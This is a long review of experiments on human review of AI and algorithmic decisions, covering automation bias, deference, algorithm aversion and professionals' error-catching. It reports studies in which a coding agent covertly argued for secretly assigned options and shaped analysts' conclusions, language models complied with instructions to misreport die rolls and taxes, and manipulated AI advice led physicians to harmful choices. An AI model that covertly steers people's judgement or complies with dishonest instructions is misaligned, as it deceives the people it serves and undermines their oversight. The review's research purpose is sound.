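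Inattention is another possible cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of displays for one group and 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering explained most of the effect of rarity on accuracy. They do not conclude that it explains the whole effect, and they measured mind wandering but did not control it, so the cause remains uncertain. If they are right, the outlook for review is worse than a change of threshold would suggest. A stricter threshold at least reduces false overrides, but people whose minds had wandered missed more targets and raised more false alarms.

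The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described the weakness of such monitoring jobs in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. Designers automate most of the work and leave operators with what they could not automate, including watching the system and stepping in when it fails. Watching is exhausting, and operators who no longer do the work get no practice at it, so they need more training than before to be ready for rare but important interventions. Her argument applies to office staff only by analogy, but the analogy seems reasonable. A benefits officer chosen as a reviewer because she could spot an odd payslip may lose that skill after years of approving a program's decisions.

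### When disagreement is costly

A reviewer may also see the error and leave it alone. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model of someone who suffers an extra personal loss if she departs from a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The loss might be an audit or public criticism. It might also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they may measure a loss from the recommendation.

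The running example is a judge who must release or detain a defendant before trial. An algorithm recommends which to do, but the judge also has her own information, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. Let A be the loss from detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, and B the loss from releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to appear. A judge who wants to minimize expected loss releases the defendant if the probability of a crime or failure to appear is no higher than A/(A + B). If A is 1 and B is 3, this threshold is 25 per cent.

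The judge may also face a personal penalty, D, but only if she releases someone against the algorithm's advice and the release goes wrong. When the algorithm recommends detention, her threshold becomes A/(A + B + D). If D is 4, the threshold falls to 12.5 per cent. If she has taken the recommendation into account and still puts the risk at 20 per cent, she ought to release the defendant, but she detains him out of fear of the penalty rather than deference to the algorithm.

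The judge faces no such penalty for a mistake that the algorithm also recommended. As D rises, she follows the algorithm more often, and her decisions get worse because she makes less use of what she alone knows. The distortion is largest when the right answer is uncertain and disappears when she is sure of it. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some settings every recommendation rule leads to worse decisions than giving no recommendation. One response they examine is for the algorithm to give no recommendation when its confidence is low.

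These results assume that the judge would otherwise weigh the evidence perfectly. If a reviewer overrides too readily, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought clinicians did, the penalty D might reduce errors by stopping more bad overrides than good ones. The model gives a reason to expect harm from punishing wrong overrides, but whether that harm occurs in a particular office depends on how good its reviewers' private judgement is.

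### An experiment on fact-checking

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) tested how people use a machine's estimate when they lose nothing by disagreeing with it. The estimates were *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that of the statements the AI rated 80 per cent likely to be true, 80 per cent were true. Anyone who followed the AI on those statements would therefore be right 80 per cent of the time. For each estimate, the researchers compared the accuracy of following it with the accuracy of the people who saw it.

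In July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of which were true. They saw the probability that OpenAI's model GPT-4o assigned to each statement. The model had no internet access, but the participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy improved their chance of winning another $20. They classified 73.5 per cent of the statements correctly, and would have scored 73.3 per cent by copying the AI.

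The averages were almost equal because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Where the AI gave a probability of 50 per cent, participants were right 62 per cent of the time, so their own research helped. Where it gave less than 33 per cent or more than 69 per cent, they did worse than if they had followed it. They *under-responded* to the AI, changing their minds less than its estimate warranted. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) reports a similar finding from earlier work on alarms, that operators shift their threshold in the direction the aid indicates, but not far enough.

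Agarwal and colleagues attribute the under-response mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29 per cent were true. The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1 points. An earlier study found that professional radiologists gave the AI too little weight but showed no sign of overconfidence, so the explanation may not hold for trained reviewers.

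Participants also worked less when the AI gave a more confident rating. They spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement rated as certainly true than on one given a 50 per cent chance of being true. This is sensible for someone paid by results, but it means that confident errors get the least scrutiny. The reduced effort did little damage on average. The damage was more noticeable for statements given less than a 25 per cent chance of being true, where the chance that a participant's own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points.

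In September 2024 the researchers compared five arrangements. About 2,000 new participants each judged statements under all five. The table also shows the AI's score without any human involvement.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
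| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimates | 74.9% |

The AI helped people, but when they had the final say on every statement, they scored about a point lower than the AI alone. Having people handle only the statements where its confidence was low gave better results than the AI alone, but even then, seeing its estimates made no clear difference.

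The researchers also estimated the effect of a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which correctly classified 86.4 per cent of a sample of 5,000 statements when it could search the web. If people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, letting them decide every case would reduce accuracy to 83.0 per cent. The break-even formula predicts such a loss when a machine improves and its reviewers do not. Letting people decide only the most doubtful 13.9 per cent of cases would raise accuracy slightly, to 86.7 per cent. These figures are projections, because no new participants took part. The answer key also contains flaws: when the researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors by hand, they traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels.

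An office may lack several things that made this experiment work. Many administrative systems approve or refuse without giving a calibrated probability, so doubtful cases are hard to pick out. The participants could also look up facts that GPT-4o could not. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if a reviewer has only part of the machine's information, automation would be more accurate than any collaboration between the two. That comparison assumes the aim is accuracy, but a reviewer may instead be judging whether a correctly applied rule does disproportionate harm.

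McLaughlin and Spiess's judge follows the machine too much, while the fact-checkers followed it too little, perhaps because their incentives differ. The judge suffers for wrongly disagreeing with the machine but not for wrongly agreeing, whereas the fact-checkers lost the same amount of money for either mistake. The same employee could therefore override the machine too often in a paid study and too rarely at work, where she might lose her job over a mistaken override.

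## Laboratory experiments on deference

Fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had to search for evidence that the AI lacked, whereas participants in an early experiment on automation bias already had evidence contradicting the machine on their screens.

### A simulated flight

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Its error rates match those in Aviation Today's (2000) account of the journal article.

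Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid did not announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

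Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions (commission errors), although the gauges or map contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed all six.

The aid announced 94 per cent of events, but students put the figure at about 81 per cent on average, so excessive faith in its reliability does not explain these results. Students who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map. But they answered after the flights and may have been explaining their own mistakes.

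Despite these errors, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They did better because the aid helped them with the 88 events it got right. But someone who always obeyed the aid would have got those 88 right, so the students improved on it by only 0.7 events. They corrected about 47 per cent of its errors but went wrong on about 5.6 per cent of the events it had handled correctly, some of them probably through slips rather than deliberate overrides. Their catch rate was therefore only slightly above the break-even rate of about 41 per cent.

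Skitka also tested whether a second person would help, in an experiment with 144 students. Some flew alone, and others had a co-pilot who shared the monitoring while working through arithmetic problems. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind. Telling students they must verify every instruction made no significant difference either. Students who had learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.6 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. However, they missed as many unannounced events as the others.

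### Which errors people catch

Most office review is more like checking a document than flying a simulated aircraft. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers chose the figures themselves and had expert answers to compare them with. Each worker saw ten tables. The analysis covered the last seven, in which four of the suggested figures were wrong.

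People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. Beck and colleagues report that participants caught 82 per cent of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of those from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know those rules, and only 21 per cent of participants accepted it. Reviewers in a benefits office might similarly spot a mistyped income but miss a formula that misapplies the law.

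Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first group rejected fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, but the requirement had no clear effect on accuracy once the researchers controlled for personal characteristics. The extra work acted like a stricter threshold for overriding, and an agency that requires written reasons for overrides but not for approvals could produce the same shift.

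Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,230 of them had answered a survey about these attitudes a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more correct figures. The sceptics' advantage may depend on the machine's high error rate. It got four of every seven figures wrong, so sceptics had fewer correct figures to change by mistake than they would have with a more accurate system.

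The emissions tables contained the evidence needed to correct each figure. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave reviewers no such evidence. They asked 292 people, mostly young and many of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject. They chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. One group had to submit the prediction unchanged, while the other could adjust it. Both could earn more by being accurate.

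Participants who could adjust the predictions changed 63 per cent of them, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw. Their changes made the results slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for the group that could not intervene. They were as likely to change a prediction from the model as one from a person, but they made smaller changes to the model's, even though the two sources gave almost identical predictions.

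Participants also did less to correct the predictions that most needed it. They changed 60 per cent of the predictions that were wrong by at least 26 points, compared with 64 per cent of the more accurate ones. When they made a change, they moved the badly wrong predictions by 9.6 points on average and the others by 11.3. The pattern was the same whether the prediction came from the model or a person. Sele and Chugunova see this as a failure of human monitors to act as an emergency brake.

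However, the task gave them little chance to do so. A large error meant a pupil had done far better or worse than the profile suggested, and participants had only the profile the model had used. A teacher who knew the pupil might have spotted the mistake. The experiment is therefore good evidence against review by someone with no extra information, but weaker against review by someone who knows the case.

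### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who doubts an output may be able to leave the case undecided and ask for more evidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments testing whether access to AI makes people less willing to withhold an answer. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

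The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer. In the conditions with money at stake, they earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: confidence ratings, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
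| 2: confidence ratings, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no confidence ratings, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: reminders of the money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer always shown, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: AI answer always shown, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people who had access to AI answered 9.2 per cent of the questions correctly in the last three experiments, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, and not only used the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. People with AI were also more confident, averaging 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100 in the second experiment, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

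Following the AI's advice was expensive when money was at stake. A wrong answer cost as much as a correct one earned, so answering made sense only for someone who was more than 50 per cent sure. In the third experiment, people without AI got 27 per cent of the questions right and 32 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 41 per cent. People with AI got 16 per cent right and 76 per cent wrong, and declined 8 per cent. On those averages, people without AI lost about 3 cents over six questions, and people with AI lost about 36 cents.

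In the same experiment, people were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. They asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake, and gave more correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues compare this with later work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick on holding people accountable for their accuracy. Beck and colleagues, however, found that a bonus made no meaningful difference to how well people checked emissions figures. The bonus was only 75 pence and went to the most accurate tenth of participants, so most may have seen little chance of winning it.

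Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know how often it was wrong, and they could reasonably have expected a language model to answer some questions about well-known films correctly. Several newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right. They also did not record whether people who rejected the advice had looked up the answer elsewhere. The results show that people will readily adopt a confident answer instead of admitting they don't know, but a reviewer who has seen a system fail repeatedly might be warier.

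### An employee who might refuse

When an organisation automates a job, it may lose an employee who would have refused a bad instruction. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how often people and machines carried out instructions to cheat. In one task, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report the results of their die rolls. Higher reports earned more money, so they could profit by asking the agent to lie. The agents were another 975 people, who had a financial incentive to follow the instructions, and four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a second task, agents reported income subject to a 35 per cent tax, which went to the Red Cross.

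When told to cheat fully, human agents complied roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the time, while the models complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. The researchers added warnings, from a general reminder about honesty to an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. The explicit ban worked best when placed at the end of the user's instructions, but the warnings usually failed to eliminate cheating. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so current systems may behave differently.

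Köbis and colleagues also found that people cheated more when they could leave the details to the machine. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, about 75 per cent when they told the machine what to report for each possible roll, and about 15 per cent when they set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. This fits Wiener's suspicion that people use machines to escape responsibility, although the researchers asked about moral emotions and found no clear explanation for the increase.

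These findings matter most where the organisation itself wants the wrong result. If South Africa used its bank test to cut the number of grant recipients, as Judge Twala found, some officials applying it by hand might have refused to reject a person over funeral money. The experiment doesn't show how many would have. Its human agents risked losing a small payment from a stranger, whereas an official who disobeys may lose her salary and pension. The officials in Merton's example followed the letter of their rule even without a computer.

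### When people reject the machine

Other experiments have found that people use algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed participants forecasts by a statistical model, a person, both or neither. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

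Whether participants knew about the machine's mistakes may partly explain why these results differ from those on deference. Sele and Chugunova gave participants no feedback on accuracy, and participants preferred the model to an equally accurate person in 66 per cent of choices, even when they could not adjust the prediction. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, three wrong figures at the start had no meaningful effect on how people treated later ones, but nobody told them the figures were wrong. A caseworker who never learns what happened after a decision may likewise have little reason to lose confidence in the system.

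In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Sele and Chugunova found a smaller effect. Letting people adjust predictions raised the share of choices in favour of the model from 66 to about 73 per cent. Participants who could modify the model made more accurate forecasts in Dietvorst and colleagues' study, but slightly less accurate ones in Sele and Chugunova's.

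Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what participants would have used instead of the model. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants would have relied on their own forecasts, which were less accurate than the model's, so persuading them to use the model improved accuracy more than their adjustments reduced it. Sele and Chugunova's participants chose between two equally accurate sources, so a preference for the model brought no gain to offset bad adjustments. Letting staff change a good system's outputs may therefore help an organisation if they would otherwise ignore the system, but it may only add errors if they already use it.

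### Averages across many experiments

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It used 370 effect sizes from these experiments, which put results from different tasks on a common scale. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This is usually considered a small effect.

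The average effect differed between types of task. Combining people with AI reduced performance in decision tasks, while the results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content, such as writing. The combination tended to outperform both people and AI alone where people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone where the AI was better. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers fit this pattern. Skitka's students are a slight exception, because the aid alone was more accurate than students working without it, but the combination did marginally better than either.

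Requiring staff and software together to match the more accurate of the two is a demanding standard. An organisation may not know in advance which will be more accurate, and a combination that is less accurate than the software alone may still be more accurate than staff were before. Human review in such a combination still fails as a check on the software, and the meta-analysis suggests that this is a real risk when the software is already more accurate than its reviewers.

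### From volunteers to employees

The rates in these experiments are poor estimates of how often employees would catch errors at work. The researchers planted far more errors than most organisations would tolerate. The machine was wrong in 12 per cent of the events in the flight simulator, in more than half the emissions figures that counted and in nearly all the answers about films. Because of the low-prevalence effect, reviewers of a better system might catch a smaller share of its errors. Real errors may also be harder to recognise than planted ones, which researchers design to be unambiguous.

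The participants were mostly students earning course credit or volunteers earning a few pounds or dollars. They had little training in the task and no experience of earlier cases. They worked for only minutes or hours, so the experiments could not measure the loss of skill or attention that Bainbridge expected from years of monitoring.

Apart from the charity that lost money in the tax task, nobody suffered from a wrong answer. A benefits officer who knows that a mistake will leave a family without food may examine the file more carefully than someone checking emissions figures. Unlike the volunteers, she may also have a manager who counts how many cases she closes and asks her to justify each override.

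## Experiments with professionals

Teachers marking schoolwork and doctors diagnosing infections usually have years of training in the task, whereas volunteers checking emissions tables for a small payment have little. If people defer to machines because they do not know the subject, professionals should catch more errors than volunteers. Experiments with teachers, data analysts, doctors and officials have found that expertise only partly protects people from passing on a machine's errors. In some of these experiments, professionals made the opposite mistake and gave the machine too little weight.

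### Teachers and a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. The researchers asked each teacher to check a mark of 5 out of 10 on a five-part exercise from the teacher's own subject. A list labelled each part correct or incorrect. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the mark, and told the others that it came from an AI grading system.

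The mark of 5 was always wrong. In the harsh arm of the experiment, four of the five parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was three points too low. In the lenient arm, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was three points too high. Any teacher could work this out by counting the correct parts.

The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's own mark and the fair one. In the harsh arm, the average gap was about 1.39 points when the 5 came from a colleague and 1.59 when it came from the AI. Adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties raised the difference to 0.30 points. The study's main result, that the gap was 22 per cent larger under the AI label, uses this adjusted figure; the raw averages differ by only about 14 per cent. In the lenient arm, the gap was about 1.9 points for a colleague's mark and 1.8 for the AI's, a difference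 that could easily be due to chance. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, fits only the harsh arm.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have had a gap of 3 points. On average, the teachers removed about half of a harsh error and between 35 and 40 per cent of a lenient one, whoever had supposedly made it. Most of the remaining error appeared under both labels. Every group saw a suggested mark before marking the work, so the experiment cannot show how much of this remaining error came from the suggestion and how much from the teachers' own marking habits.

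The reason the AI label mattered only for harsh marks is less certain. The teachers rated the original grader's ability, fairness, intentions, responsibility and reasoning. Goulas and colleagues' statistical analysis suggests that teachers let a harsh AI mark stand because its harshness made the system look competent. But the teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both arms, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying the mark they had just chosen. The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive.

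Teaching experience made no significant difference to the effect of the AI label. The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology, but no clear effect on those who were older, less qualified, taught science or were less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these contrasts because some of the margins of error overlap. Even so, the results do not support the idea that an organisation can protect itself by choosing reviewers who are confident with technology.

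Many of the teachers were wary of AI grading, and their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Megalokonomou, quoted by Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, concludes that distrust did not make them more vigilant and may have had the opposite effect. This conclusion is based on the teachers' average opinion and average behaviour, which do not show that the most distrustful teachers deferred to the AI most. Among the online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment, sceptics caught more errors than people who viewed AI favourably. The Greek results by confidence with technology point, if anything, in the same direction.

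Some teachers commented on facts that no marking system would have, such as illness, learning difficulties and abuse at home. One asked how to mark a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. These are questions of judgement, but the experiment tested only whether teachers would correct a sum. They had the answer in front of them and no time pressure, and no pupil would receive the mark. Real marking is more ambiguous, which the researchers say could make teachers either rely on the machine more or think for themselves more.

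### Analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

Many professional decisions have no checklist and no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic tested this assumption on its own product, Claude. The full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes an experiment with 50 analysts who specialise in causal inference, the use of data to work out whether one thing causes another.

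The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, assessing an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate whether the programme raised productivity and then recommend extending or ending it. The work involved four choices about method, each with two defensible options. For each choice an analyst faced, the researchers picked one option at random and instructed the analyst's agent to argue for it, without the analyst's knowledge. The agent had to be honest, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted that position.

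*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate of agreement for each.

| Choice | Two defensible options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or yield per hectare | 92% |
| Weighting | By production, or every farm equally | 90% |
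| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels, or changes over time | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or enrolled farms only | 81% |

On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. A coin toss had decided which option the agent favoured, so the figure would have been about 50 per cent if the agent had had no influence. Analysts were therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86 per cent against 14 per cent).

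When analysts had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other option, they switched in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed with them. People sometimes change their minds anyway, so the agent's opposition accounts for most of the switching but not quite all. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77 per cent of the decisions. The switching rates therefore probably rest on a few dozen decisions, and are less precise than the 86 per cent.

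The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured ending the programme. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that the effect was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics (p = 0.069). By this stage the analysts could check the agent's opinion against a numerical estimate and the cooperative's threshold of 3 to 4 per cent for a worthwhile gain in productivity.

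However, that estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the agent's four assigned preferences were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. An analyst could therefore resist the agent's final advice and still reach a conclusion largely determined by the coin tosses.

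Both options were defensible in every decision, so the study does not show whether analysts miss errors, and its 86 per cent figure measures only influence. TecnoAndroid argues that accepting a sound case is not the same as giving up one's judgement, and an analyst who saw little difference between two methods could reasonably take the one on offer. This objection is weaker where nobody considered the alternative. The agents rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39 per cent of decisions, KIberblick reports, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and these decisions come closest to deference.

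When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. In addition, 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the others, and nobody suspected that its preferences had been assigned. Professionals can also misjudge how AI affects their speed. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by the research organisation METR in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. A reviewer's signed statement that she reached her own view is therefore weak evidence that she did.

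The agent may also have made the work better. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports on another 11 analysts who chose to work without it. Six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and the group took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. They had less experience on average and had chosen to work without the agent, so the comparison does not show that the agent caused the difference. Still, it is a reason not to assume that analysts would have done better if they had ignored the agent.

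Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one task with artificial data, that the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and that the agent had been told to take sides. Almost a third of the analysts had no more than two years' experience, and the researchers registered their plan of analysis only after 17 participants had started. An ordinary agent might argue less strongly for particular options, but when the researchers ran one without an assigned preference, it still chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If many analysts follow agents that favour the same options, their reports will tend to share the same assumptions, and a second analyst using the same agent would be a poor check on the first.

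### Doctors given wrong advice

The cases in medical experiments usually have a right answer, so researchers can count errors. In an early example, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Each suggestion was a category on radiologists' standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. After ten images with correct suggestions, the radiologists saw 40 more, 12 of them with a wrong suggestion.

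| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column shows the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists corrected. That share more than doubled with experience, which is the clearest sign in these studies that expertise protects against the machine's errors. But even the very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected.

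Under the formula for errors after review, the rates in the table would leave inexperienced radiologists with about 38 per cent of the 40 images wrong, moderately experienced ones with 36 per cent and very experienced ones with 29 per cent. Copying every suggestion would have given an error rate of 30 per cent, so only the very experienced group would improve on the machine, and only slightly. This calculation treats any departure from the correct category as an error, however small, and wrong suggestions were again far more common than in daily use. In trials of working screening programmes, AI and radiologists have done well together.

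*Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by Hudes, describes a more recent experiment, reported in a 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed. In it, 225 physicians read cases about critically ill neurological patients, each accompanied by AI advice. When the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4 per cent of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0 per cent when the advice was sound. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

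The difference between those figures combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Separating them would require knowing how often physicians make harmful choices without advice. The experiment also resembles an attack more than an ordinary fault, because an attacker can target decisions where the wrong choice looks plausible, while a faulty program may make mistakes that look absurd. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that medical training alone is enough for physicians to spot a well-presented bad recommendation.

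### Doctors who discount the machine

Other doctors have been too suspicious of AI. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, surveyed 372 primary care doctors from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. The doctors read descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, and gave a diagnosis and a treatment decision before and after seeing further evidence. Some doctors saw an AI prediction, and others saw the result of a dipstick test, a routine urine test. The researchers gave both the same accuracy, so a doctor concerned only with accuracy would have reacted to them in the same way.

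The doctors changed their estimates 41 per cent less in response to the AI than to the dipstick. Around a third largely ignored the AI. Administrative records showed that these doctors' clinics used less technology. Their clinical practice and prescribing were similar to those of doctors who used the tool, so they do not appear to have been unusually good doctors who needed less help.

The doctors who did use the AI often used it badly. They treated positive and negative results as equally informative, although they were not. They also showed *correlation neglect*, counting overlapping evidence as if it were independent. When they saw the AI prediction alongside a signal that added nothing to it, they became more certain than the evidence justified, which in this experiment led them to prescribe more antibiotics. Huang and colleagues found both scepticism and overuse of the same information,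 and a hospital that urged its doctors to trust the AI more would have corrected only the scepticism.

Radiologists showed a similar combination in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers varied whether radiologists reading chest X-rays saw AI predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and they did not allow for both readings coming from the same image. The researchers calculated that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be best to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

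### Officials, recruiters and bankers

Public officials resemble the reviewers who handle benefits and fines more than doctors do. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that cast doubt on it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments.

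The researchers also looked for *selective adherence*, in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. Members of the public did this in the second experiment, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not apply to officials in general.

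Their finding on automation bias also concerns only whether people favor a computer over an expert, not whether they check either one. Someone who accepts everything from both shows no preference for the computer. In the lenient arm, for example, the Greek teachers treated the AI and a colleague alike and left most of the error in place.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested whether reviewers would stop biased recommendations. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the AI's recommendations, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

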